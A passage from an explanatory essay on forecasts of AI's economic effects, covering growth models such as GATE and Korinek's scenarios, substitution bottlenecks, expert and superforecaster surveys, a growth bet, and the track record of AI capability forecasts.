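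3. **Automation raises output.** AI workers take over the tasks they can do, and people move to the remaining ones. Together with buildings and machines, they produce the world's output.
4. **Output funds more investment.** An imaginary planner divides the output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI so as to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time.

Growth speeds up because AI workers are much easier to multiply than people. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), written by two of the model's authors, reports that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate about 50 to 70% of tasks.

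With its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider "extremely unlikely". They added three optional obstacles to the model: AI companies invest less because they can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors don't know how much work AI will be able to do, and people whose tasks AI takes over can't switch to other tasks. With all three in place, the model still projects growth of 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

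The model's investment figures are a good reason to distrust its dates. GATE's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The largest technology companies will probably spend about $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, less than 3% of that. When Potlogea and Ho included the first two obstacles, the planner still spent about 15% of world output. They can't fully explain the discrepancy, but suggest it is some evidence that the world is investing too little. It is at least as good evidence that the model leaves out something investors can see.

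Cunningham quotes *GATE*'s lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Erdil thinks such growth will take longer to arrive and that the model could be wrong. *GATE* lists many of its omissions, including the difference between manual and cognitive tasks and any technological progress outside AI. The first omission probably makes the projected growth too fast, and the second probably makes it too slow.

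### If AI can do everything

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 model, which Cunningham also summarizes, ranks tasks by complexity, measured by how much computing they require. In the model, AI can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. The three scenarios differ in whether there is a most complex task and, if so, when AI reaches it.

In the business-as-usual scenario, tasks have no upper limit on complexity, so there is always work that only people can do. In the baseline AGI scenario, AI can do every task within 20 years. Growth rises about tenfold to 18% a year, and wages eventually fall by around 85%. In the aggressive scenario, full automation takes only five years and output doubles every four years, which is growth of about 19% a year. This is hardly more than in the baseline, so the main effect of faster automation is that growth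 speeds up sooner.

As long as some essential tasks need people, machines make human work more valuable. Once machines can do nearly everything, labor is no longer scarce, so output soars and wages collapse. Nobody will pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. Everyone in the model still has a job, but it pays about 15% of what it used to.

Even full automation wouldn't guarantee explosive growth in official GDP figures. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) argues that we can infer little from economic theory alone about how fast GDP would grow if AI did all the work and new products kept appearing.

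### Bottlenecks

Suppose AI makes half of the economy's output free, while the other half's output stays fixed. The effect on total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch to something when it becomes relatively cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% fall in a good's relative price raises the relative quantity sold by only about 0.5%, so people spend a smaller share of their money on it.

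If a and b are the outputs of the two halves compared with today, then with this elasticity

total output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

With b fixed at 1, a tenfold increase in a raises total output by 82%. Another tenfold increase brings the total gain to 98%. Total output can only double, however large a becomes. If the doubling takes 15 years, output grows by about 4.7% a year.

The result is extremely sensitive to the elasticity:

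| Elasticity of substitution | Total output if half the economy becomes free | Growth a year over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times today's | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.8 times | 7.2% |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 20% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

An economist can therefore predict either ordinary or explosive growth from the same amount of automation. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19% over decades. In the table's example, an elasticity of 0.2 also gives 19%.

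Nobody knows the right value. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in Anthropic's scenarios, a value that goes back to a study of just three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below one to above one. GATE's default is about 0.6. Because the two models use similar values, most of the difference between their results must come from something else.

One difference is that the example holds the second half's output fixed. If everyone who used to work in the free half moved to the other half and doubled its output, total output would quadruple instead of double, growing 9.7% a year over 15 years. In practice, those workers would also need training, equipment and land.

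The half that needs people may also shrink. With GATE's elasticity, unlimited free AI labor and workers who can switch tasks, automating 30% of tasks would multiply the economy's effective labor by at most 2.5, automating 50% by at most 5.8, and automating 90% by at most roughly 350. Each level of automation gives a limited, one-time gain, but the limit rises very steeply as the last tasks are automated. The dispute over explosive growth is therefore largely about how quickly AI can take over the tasks that are hardest to automate.

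### Does AI speed up research?

Faster research could raise growth in every industry, including those where AI does little of the work itself. However, ideas seem to be getting harder to find. In Korinek and colleagues' calibration, each 1% rise in total factor productivity (TFP) makes the next 1% require about 3% more research. Permanently doubling research would then raise TFP by about 25% in the long run, but would not permanently raise its growth rate.

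Growth can explode only if technology adds to research faster than ideas get harder to find. That could happen if AI systems did the research and each advance made it possible to run many more of them, or better ones.

Research has bottlenecks too. The economist Ben Jones and co-authors estimate that AI could raise research output in computer science and statistics as much as 15-fold if it did all the non-physical work, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*. In chemistry and biology, where people would still have to run experiments, output would rise only three- or fourfold. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones show that such bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas.

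The models can produce very fast growth without a general acceleration of research. GATE gets its 30% growth with no progress outside AI hardware and software. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, faster research leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. Korinek and colleagues call these research effects a likely lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

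### Anthropic's scenarios

The table below shows where each of Anthropic's three scenarios stands at the start of 2030. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2% a year. Cognitive workers are those in management, professional, sales and office jobs, about 62% of the workforce.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages of cognitive workers, compared with no AI | +0.4% | -0.3% | -11.5% |
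| Wages of other workers, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Growth in the extreme scenario is nearly as fast as in Korinek and Suh's baseline, but the average wage rises by about 10% instead of collapsing. This is because AI in this model does only cognitive work, so electricians and nursing aides become scarcer compared with everything else and their pay rises. If robots could also do their jobs, the result might look much more like Korinek and Suh's. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030.

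The result also depends on how easily the economy can add data centers and other capital. Depending on that assumption alone, GDP in 2030 in the extreme scenario could be 21% to 43% higher than without AI, with a main estimate of 32%.

The scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues argue that economists will be able to tell from later data which scenario the economy is in, because they can measure how many tasks AI does and how much it saves on each.

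### The case for 4 to 5%

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be remarkable, since US growth during the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7% in 1999, and the median forecast in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is 2.5%.

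They advise thinking first about how much richer people will be, and then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Growth also can't jump overnight. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, the economy would have to grow by 6.1% a year for the next ten to double within the 15 years.

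Moll and Imas stress that a standard textbook model can produce double-digit growth if machines replace labor and thereby remove the main limit on expansion. But they argue that this requires five conditions to all hold.

For growth to accelerate sharply, AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. Surveys of adoption support skepticism that this will happen, since US workers still use AI for only a small share of their hours. Delay also lowers the growth rate substantially. If output doubles over 30 years instead of 15, it grows by just 2.3% a year instead of 4.7%.

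According to the bottleneck argument, rapid growth requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Moll and Imas expect bottlenecks in messy jobs, in "relational goods", where the buyer wants a human being, and in scarce physical inputs. Families that save money on software and legal advice may spend it on houses in good locations, which AI can't make more of.

Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. If wages fell as they do in Korinek and Suh's model, most households would have less to spend. The owners of the machines could make up for this by consuming more or by building more machines, and growth models generally assume that they do. It is much less certain that they would during an actual collapse in wages.

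Another condition is that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy economic value. This seems less demanding than the other conditions unless serious attacks become common, because a single attack might only interrupt production.

The final condition is that AI automates research and technology advances explosively. This may be necessary to keep growth in double digits for decades, but GATE and Anthropic's extreme scenario both reach double-digit growth without it. Moll and Imas probably overstate their case when they say all five conditions must hold.

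They suggest that people who expect more growth may be extrapolating from their own surroundings. A programmer at an AI company who sees work speed up enormously may assume the rest of the economy will follow. Motivated reasoning and the elegance of growth theory may also influence their forecasts.

### The case for faster growth

Moll and Imas direct their argument partly at Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in a New York Times interview in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. Over 15 years, that would make the economy four to eight times as large. With an elasticity of 0.5, fourfold growth is just possible if AI makes half of the economy free and every displaced worker becomes productive in the other half. Eightfold growth would require more automation or a higher elasticity. Others expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite a post in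 which Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

Potlogea and Ho make the best published case for rapid growth, arguing that economists overrate bottlenecks. In the GATE model, growth surges long before full automation, and the surge usually still happens when bottlenecks are much more severe than in the default settings. Potlogea and Ho also warn that a modeler who keeps adding obstacles until the results look normal may only be forcing the desired answer. Their case came out more than a year before Moll and Imas's essay, so it doesn't answer all of the essay's points.

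That is a fair warning, but GATE omits some of the obstacles Moll and Imas describe. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model doesn't explicitly include the slow spread of technology through the economy or the robots needed for manual work. Slow adoption is one of the few things already clear from the data on AI, so adding these obstacles would not be an arbitrary way to moderate the results.

The two sides disagree less than it seems from their headline numbers. Potlogea and Ho recommend only moderate confidence, and their example of excessive skepticism is putting the chance of growth above 30% a year by the end of the century below 1%. Moll and Imas limit their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Explosive growth in the 2050s would fit both positions.

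### Two thresholds

In November 2026, Imas and a different group of co-authors argued that the timing of AI's economic effects may depend on when AI crosses two thresholds, which EconoTimes describes as competence in individual tasks and coordination within firms. AI that is good at writing, coding and math can gradually change wages, prices and the division of work between people and machines without changing the structure of industries much.

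Coordination could bring more sudden change. Large firms need managers, meetings and rules to keep people's work consistent, which limits how fast they can grow. If AI agents became good enough at working together, a firm might expand by running more of them. Imas and co-authors think that beyond a critical point, employment, wages and market concentration could change abruptly.

This would make economic data a poor early warning. The effects of better AI could stay small for years and then grow quickly, without a comparable jump in any single model's ability. GATE can't represent such a change because it has a planner instead of competing firms. Tests of individual tasks would probably miss it too. The argument doesn't necessarily conflict with Imas's view on growth, though, because a few firms could take over an industry without GDP growing by 10% a year.

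### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes what would follow from a set of assumptions, while a forecast also judges how likely that outcome is. Korinek and colleagues, like Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh, offer only scenarios. GATE presents its model as a tool for qualitative insights, not precise numbers.

These qualifications easily get lost. Cunningham's table lists GATE's 30% in the same column as Acemoglu's 0.07, although Acemoglu was stating what he expected and Erdil doesn't believe the 30%. In 2023 Korinek's name was attached to 2.8 points of extra growth, in 2024 to 18% growth, and in 2026 to anything from 2.4 to 15.4%. The figures differ because he was working out the consequences of different assumptions, not because he changed his mind each time.

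Charts can give the same false impression, because readers may assume that lines drawn side by side are about equally likely. Moneywise describes a Dallas Fed chart that shows four paths for US living standards to 2050: growth at the 1.9% trend, a modest boost from AI to 2.1%, a beneficial "singularity" (runaway AI progress), and a disastrous one.

Even careful economists can read a probability into a scenario. Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. Growth that fast requires extreme inputs in the model, but calling them extreme doesn't make them unlikely. The middle scenario, "substantial," can also seem like a forecast. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities and use, and the median growth rate implied by their answers was 5.3%, close to the 5.4% in that scenario. This shows that the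 public's expectations are similar to the scenario, but it doesn't show that those expectations are right.

A bet forces people to make a real forecast. Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, joined by three others, agreed on one in August 2026 and published the terms as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, official inflation-adjusted US GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak has to be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics start to include AI systems.

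MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for MacAskill only if he puts the chance of such growth above 20%, and for Moll only if he puts it lower. Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would be just enough for MacAskill to win.

However, the bet covers only part of the disagreement. If GDP per person grew by 14% a year from 2027 through 2033, it would be 2.5 times as high by the end. Moll would still win MacAskill's $10,000, even though Amodei would have been right about growth.

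## What do experts predict when asked for numbers?

The bet between Moll and MacAskill shows the odds that a handful of people accept on one question. The most detailed survey so far is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues. From October 2025 to February 2026, they gathered forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy (the "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

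### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues asked for conditional forecasts as well as overall ones, because the same growth forecast can rest on very different beliefs about AI. Respondents predicted growth, jobs and wealth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and gave the probability that each scenario would best match the world at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
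| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves difficult problems | Runs labs with human assistants and makes steady improvements | Finishes years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Business | Handles an assistant's hour-long tasks | Manages projects lasting several days | Runs a company as well as a highly competent chief executive |
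| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Physical work | Unloads the dishwasher in some homes | Drives anywhere people can and does the dishes in any US home | Does housework anywhere in the world, faster than most people |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and the computing costs no more than the professional's pay for the same amount of time.

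On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. That adds up to a 61% chance of at least moderate progress, compared with 55% among superforecasters.

### How much of this exists already?

By December 2026, four years before the deadline, AI had surpassed the slow scenario in software and mathematics. The best models complete about half of METR's week-long tasks. If their success rate falls with task length as in the earlier example of METR's curve, they complete about 80% of eight-hour tasks, well above the 50% in the slow scenario. But METR's tasks have clear instructions, which many freelance jobs lack.

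A 50% success rate on week-long tasks is far from the "almost all" of the moderate scenario. On the same curve, a model would need a time horizon 30 times as long to complete 95% of them. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, reaching that length will take about a year and a half.

In mathematics, the Navier–Stokes solution resembles the rapid scenario, but it probably doesn't meet the cost condition, because running 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours almost certainly cost more than paying one mathematician for the same time. The rapid scenario also includes breakthroughs such as cancer cures tailored to individual patients.

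AI is further behind in business and physical work. Epoch AI tested six models in November, and none met its standard for employees on any task, so a manager could not safely hand them a project lasting several days. No robotaxi can yet drive everywhere a person can, and no robot can reliably do the dishes in every American home.

The economists' 39% for slow progress now looks too high, unless the experts who judge AI in 2030 give robots much more weight than software and research.

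### Small changes in growth, larger ones in work

The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 through 2029, close to the 2.4% of the previous five years. The conditional medians were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting them by the average probabilities gives almost exactly the overall forecast:

0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

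Even an economist certain of rapid progress would typically have expected growth of only 3.3%. Still, 2.5% was higher than all nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, except the White House budget office's.

The table below gives the median forecasts for mid-century. Labor force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over, outside the military and institutions such as prisons, who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in early 2025.

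| | GDP growth, 2045–2049 | With rapid progress | Participation, 2050 | With rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

In the economists' rapid scenario, the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. Growth would still be slower than from 1951 to 1973, when it averaged about 4.1%.

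The fall in labor force participation would be more unusual, since the annual rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs. Economists expected unemployment of only 6% in this scenario, so most of the people without work would have stopped looking for it. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023.

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labor force participation to AI. Economists expected a participation rate of 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid. Applied to today's population, that 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which the paper rounds to 10 million. AI's share of the fall could be larger, because the Congressional Budget Office expects participation to stay near 62%. If that is right, aging and other trends explain almost none of the decline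 to 55%.

Economists most often wrote that such capable AI would add so little to growth because it would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and computers did. According to the institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some were skeptical because no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Others pointed to shortages of energy and chips, an aging population, trade wars and falling immigration.

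The median economist expected labor productivity to grow by 2.0% a year through 2029, barely above the recent 1.9%. US executives seem more hopeful, since they expect AI to add about three quarters of a percentage point a year to their firms' productivity.

### The spread behind the medians

The experts are less certain than their medians suggest. The typical economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for economic growth in the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress. The range for labor force participation in 2050 was 45.5% to 61%. The lower end would mean tens of millions fewer people working or looking for work.

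Respondents also disagreed. About a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s if progress was rapid, roughly what Amodei suggested, while another quarter expected 3.1% or less. A quarter of superforecasters saw at least a one-in-ten chance that participation would fall to 15% or lower. A policymaker who planned only for the median participation forecast of 55% would ignore outcomes that some of these forecasters take seriously.

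### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded from published forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters mostly differ over how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this with their economists' answers:

1. They turned each economist's low, middle and high forecasts of growth into a bell curve. Each economist has one curve for the overall forecast and another for rapid progress.
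2. They calculated what each economist must expect without rapid progress for the two curves to be consistent. This combines the slow and moderate scenarios into one.
3. They pooled all the curves, weighted by the scenario probabilities, and calculated the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.
4. They divided the variance among its sources.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 | Share |
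|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists expecting different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists giving the rapid scenario different probabilities | 0.3% |

Disagreement about growth in a given scenario accounts for roughly 50 times as much variance as disagreement about whether rapid progress will happen. For participation in 2050, the two kinds of disagreement account for 39.7% and 0.2% of the variance. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree more about the effects of capable AI than about its arrival. Most of the variance, though, comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists.

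The result arises largely because economists expect AI to have little effect on growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, this 13-point gap changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If economists expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, as in the GATE model, the same gap would change the forecast by more than 3 points.

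Cunningham could therefore still be right about published forecasts, which assume very different AI systems. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to imagine the same AI, the economists still expected different effects.

The test also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress is. A quarter gave it a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides this disagreement. But moderate progress adds only 0.6 points to growth, so a rough calculation suggests that the hidden disagreement accounts for about 2% of the variance, far too little to overturn the result for 2030.

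A bigger reason for caution is that about two thirds of the 16.1% comes from forecasts of growth without rapid AI progress. Economists whose forecasts differ in that case may disagree about immigration or trade rather than AI. However, the combined slow and moderate scenario also has 86% of the probability, so the rapid scenario contributes about three times as much disagreement per unit of probability as the combined one.

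Each scenario also bundles thinking, writing and physical work together. An economist who imagines rapid progress with excellent software but clumsy robots will expect less growth than one who imagines capable robots too. The test counts this difference as a disagreement about economics, even though it comes from different assumptions about AI. According to Karger and colleagues, the written explanations suggest that respondents mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction, toward faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

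For 2050, the test is much weaker because the scenarios stop in 2030. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, explains the problem in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). He expects AI and robots to replace most human labor during the 2030s, whether progress through 2030 is moderate or rapid. Someone who expects progress to stop in 2031 could agree with him about AI's abilities in 2030 and about economic theory, yet make a completely different forecast for 2050, and that difference would count as economic under the test.

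He also doubts that ability and adoption can be separated over such a long period, because companies run by AI could speed up adoption. Economists who rely on the history of electricity may be leaving this out.

### Who answered, and what they saw first

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. They later excluded some respondents for not meeting their criteria. Among AI company staff, 30 responded out of about 2,200 names, some of them duplicates. Bayesian Investor suspects that those who expected the largest effects were too busy to take part, which would make the AI experts' forecasts too low. The survey paid $100 an hour, which was probably little incentive for people at leading AI companies.

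The economists who responded were younger, less often cited and more often European than those Karger and colleagues had invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and location barely changed the results, but no adjustment can correct for bias if people with particular views on AI were more likely to respond.

The way Karger and colleagues presented the questions may also have kept the forecasts close to past growth. Their survey displayed historical data prominently, and they acknowledge that respondents may have relied on it too much. Respondents also saw how an earlier panel had divided its answers among the three AI scenarios. That panel gave moderate progress 47.9%, and the economists gave it 47.4% on average.

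Asking differently can produce a much higher number. Korinek and colleagues asked US adults about AI's future, and the answers implied median growth of 5.3%. The public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast growth directly, with a median of 2.4%. The periods differ somewhat, but the gap is still large. People who forecast growth directly may anchor on past growth, or they may sensibly allow for obstacles that a model leaves out.

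Bayesian Investor, one of the survey's participants, made forecasts far from the median. He gave rapid progress a 49% chance and expected the economy to grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make it more than 250 times as large. He thinks many of the survey's forecasts will prove too cautious by a factor of about ten. Superforecasters earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, so a good record doesn't make any of them a reliable guide to growth in 2050.

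### The panel that keeps answering

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year project of monthly surveys, because one survey can't show whether experts change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. The panel, known as LEAP, started with 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

The institute's first question about AI progress was easy to misread. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Someone who expects 60% of panelists to choose moderate progress and 20% to choose rapid progress may be almost certain that moderate will be the most common choice. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error, according to a discussion below its launch post,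 *Introducing LEAP*. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice.

In February 2026, LEAP members answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress a 25% chance, compared with 10% and 40% in the original survey. Over the winter, experts may have come to expect faster progress, but the two groups also contained different people.

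The higher probabilities hardly changed the economic forecasts. The median economist on the panel also expected growth of 2.5% through 2029. The economists estimated that raising the probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points adds less than 0.1 percentage points to growth.

LEAP also surveyed computer scientists, who gave rapid progress a 15% chance, lower than the economists did. But they expected rapid progress to bring growth of 5% a year through 2029, compared with the economists' 3%. At least between these two groups, the difference in growth forecasts is due more to beliefs about the economy than to beliefs about AI.

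Before November 2025, LEAP's experts predicted that workers would use generative AI in 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a page on a forecasting site. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected 10% at the start of 2030, or 24% if AI progressed rapidly.

The St. Louis Fed's estimate of adoption was already 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. By early 2030, it will reach about 12% if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, or about 18% if it keeps growing at the same annual rate. The economists' forecast therefore implies that adoption will slow, while the LEAP forecast matches continued exponential growth.

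*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the institute repeated its first survey's question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating questions makes it possible to separate changes of mind from changes in who responds.

Some effects that LEAP asks about would barely show up in GDP. LEAP's forecasters expect life expectancy to rise by ten years if AI progress is rapid, according to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected no gain in life satisfaction from faster progress.

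### Forecasting sites and interest rates

Online forecasting sites update their numbers continually, but they often have few participants. On Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the median forecasts in June 2026 were that US employment would be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how sharply these forecasts differ from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. Turan runs Metaculus, so he has an interest in showing that its forecasts add useful information. On December 5, the hub's statistics page showed a median of 27 active forecasters per question.

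Small prediction markets can also be out of date. The page with LEAP's adoption forecasts includes a play-money market where traders put the chance that AI will assist with less than 5% of work hours in 2027 at 14%. The share was already above 5% in 2026. The market may be out of date, or some traders may expect the share to fall or be measured differently.

Bond markets are much larger, and investors can lose real money in them. People who expect to be richer save less, which raises interest rates. Long-term rates were low in 2023, so the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish inferred that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. Halperin later worked on Karger and colleagues' survey.

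A simple model shows why it is difficult to infer growth expectations from interest rates. Suppose each doubling of people's consumption makes them better off by the same amount, and ignore their impatience. If everyone expects consumption per person to grow by 2% a year, the inflation-adjusted interest rate on a 20-year bond is 2%, and if everyone expects 15% growth, the rate is 15%. But if people see a 20% chance of 15% growth and an 80% chance of 2%, the rate is only about 3%. With 15% growth, people would be 16 times as rich after 20 years and would hardly need the bond's payment, so its price depends mostly on the 2% case.

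Government borrowing and the data center boom can also raise rates, so a one-point increase would be weak evidence that investors expect explosive growth. A serious risk of human extinction would also raise rates by discouraging saving, so the increase wouldn't show that investors expect a good outcome. The economists' forecasts would be even harder to detect in bond prices, because a 14% chance of one extra point of growth raises expected growth by only 0.14 points.

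## How accurate have forecasts of AI's abilities been?

Every forecast of AI's economic effects depends on a forecast of its abilities. Forecasts of abilities are easier to check, because test results come out within months, while GDP growth has many causes.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually score probabilities with the Brier score:

score = (forecast - outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 5% scores 0.90 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Over many questions, forecasters do best by giving the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 40% chance can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, but 0.36 by saying 5%.

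A badly chosen set of questions can still mislead. If all the questions concern events that happened, the best score goes to whoever answered 100% every time. A fair test of AI forecasts has to include events that people expected but that didn't happen.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity and related trends. The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened in AI:

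| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the AI experts. Both groups would have done much better by forecasting 50% each time. But the same improvement in language models caused all four failures, so they are not independent.

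Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, for example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Experts may simply tend to be optimistic about their own field, a tendency that happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

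Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur, but it would have failed badly on the AI tests.

An earlier experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 also found that experts and superforecasters were too cautious. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, actual performance on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of what they had predicted.

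### Predictions for 2025

Forecasters predicted AI's 2025 test results much more accurately. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. The last column below shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median forecaster expected.

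| Test | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
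| FrontierMath (very difficult math) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five tests, the true score fell inside these ranges 81% of the time on average, very close to the intended 80%, although only about four in ten respondents gave a usable range.

Most of these forecasters found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their enthusiasm may have helped them as a group, but those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the test scores no better than the rest. In the 2022 tournament, too, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. How well someone predicts test scores a year ahead is therefore weak evidence of whether they are right about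 2040.

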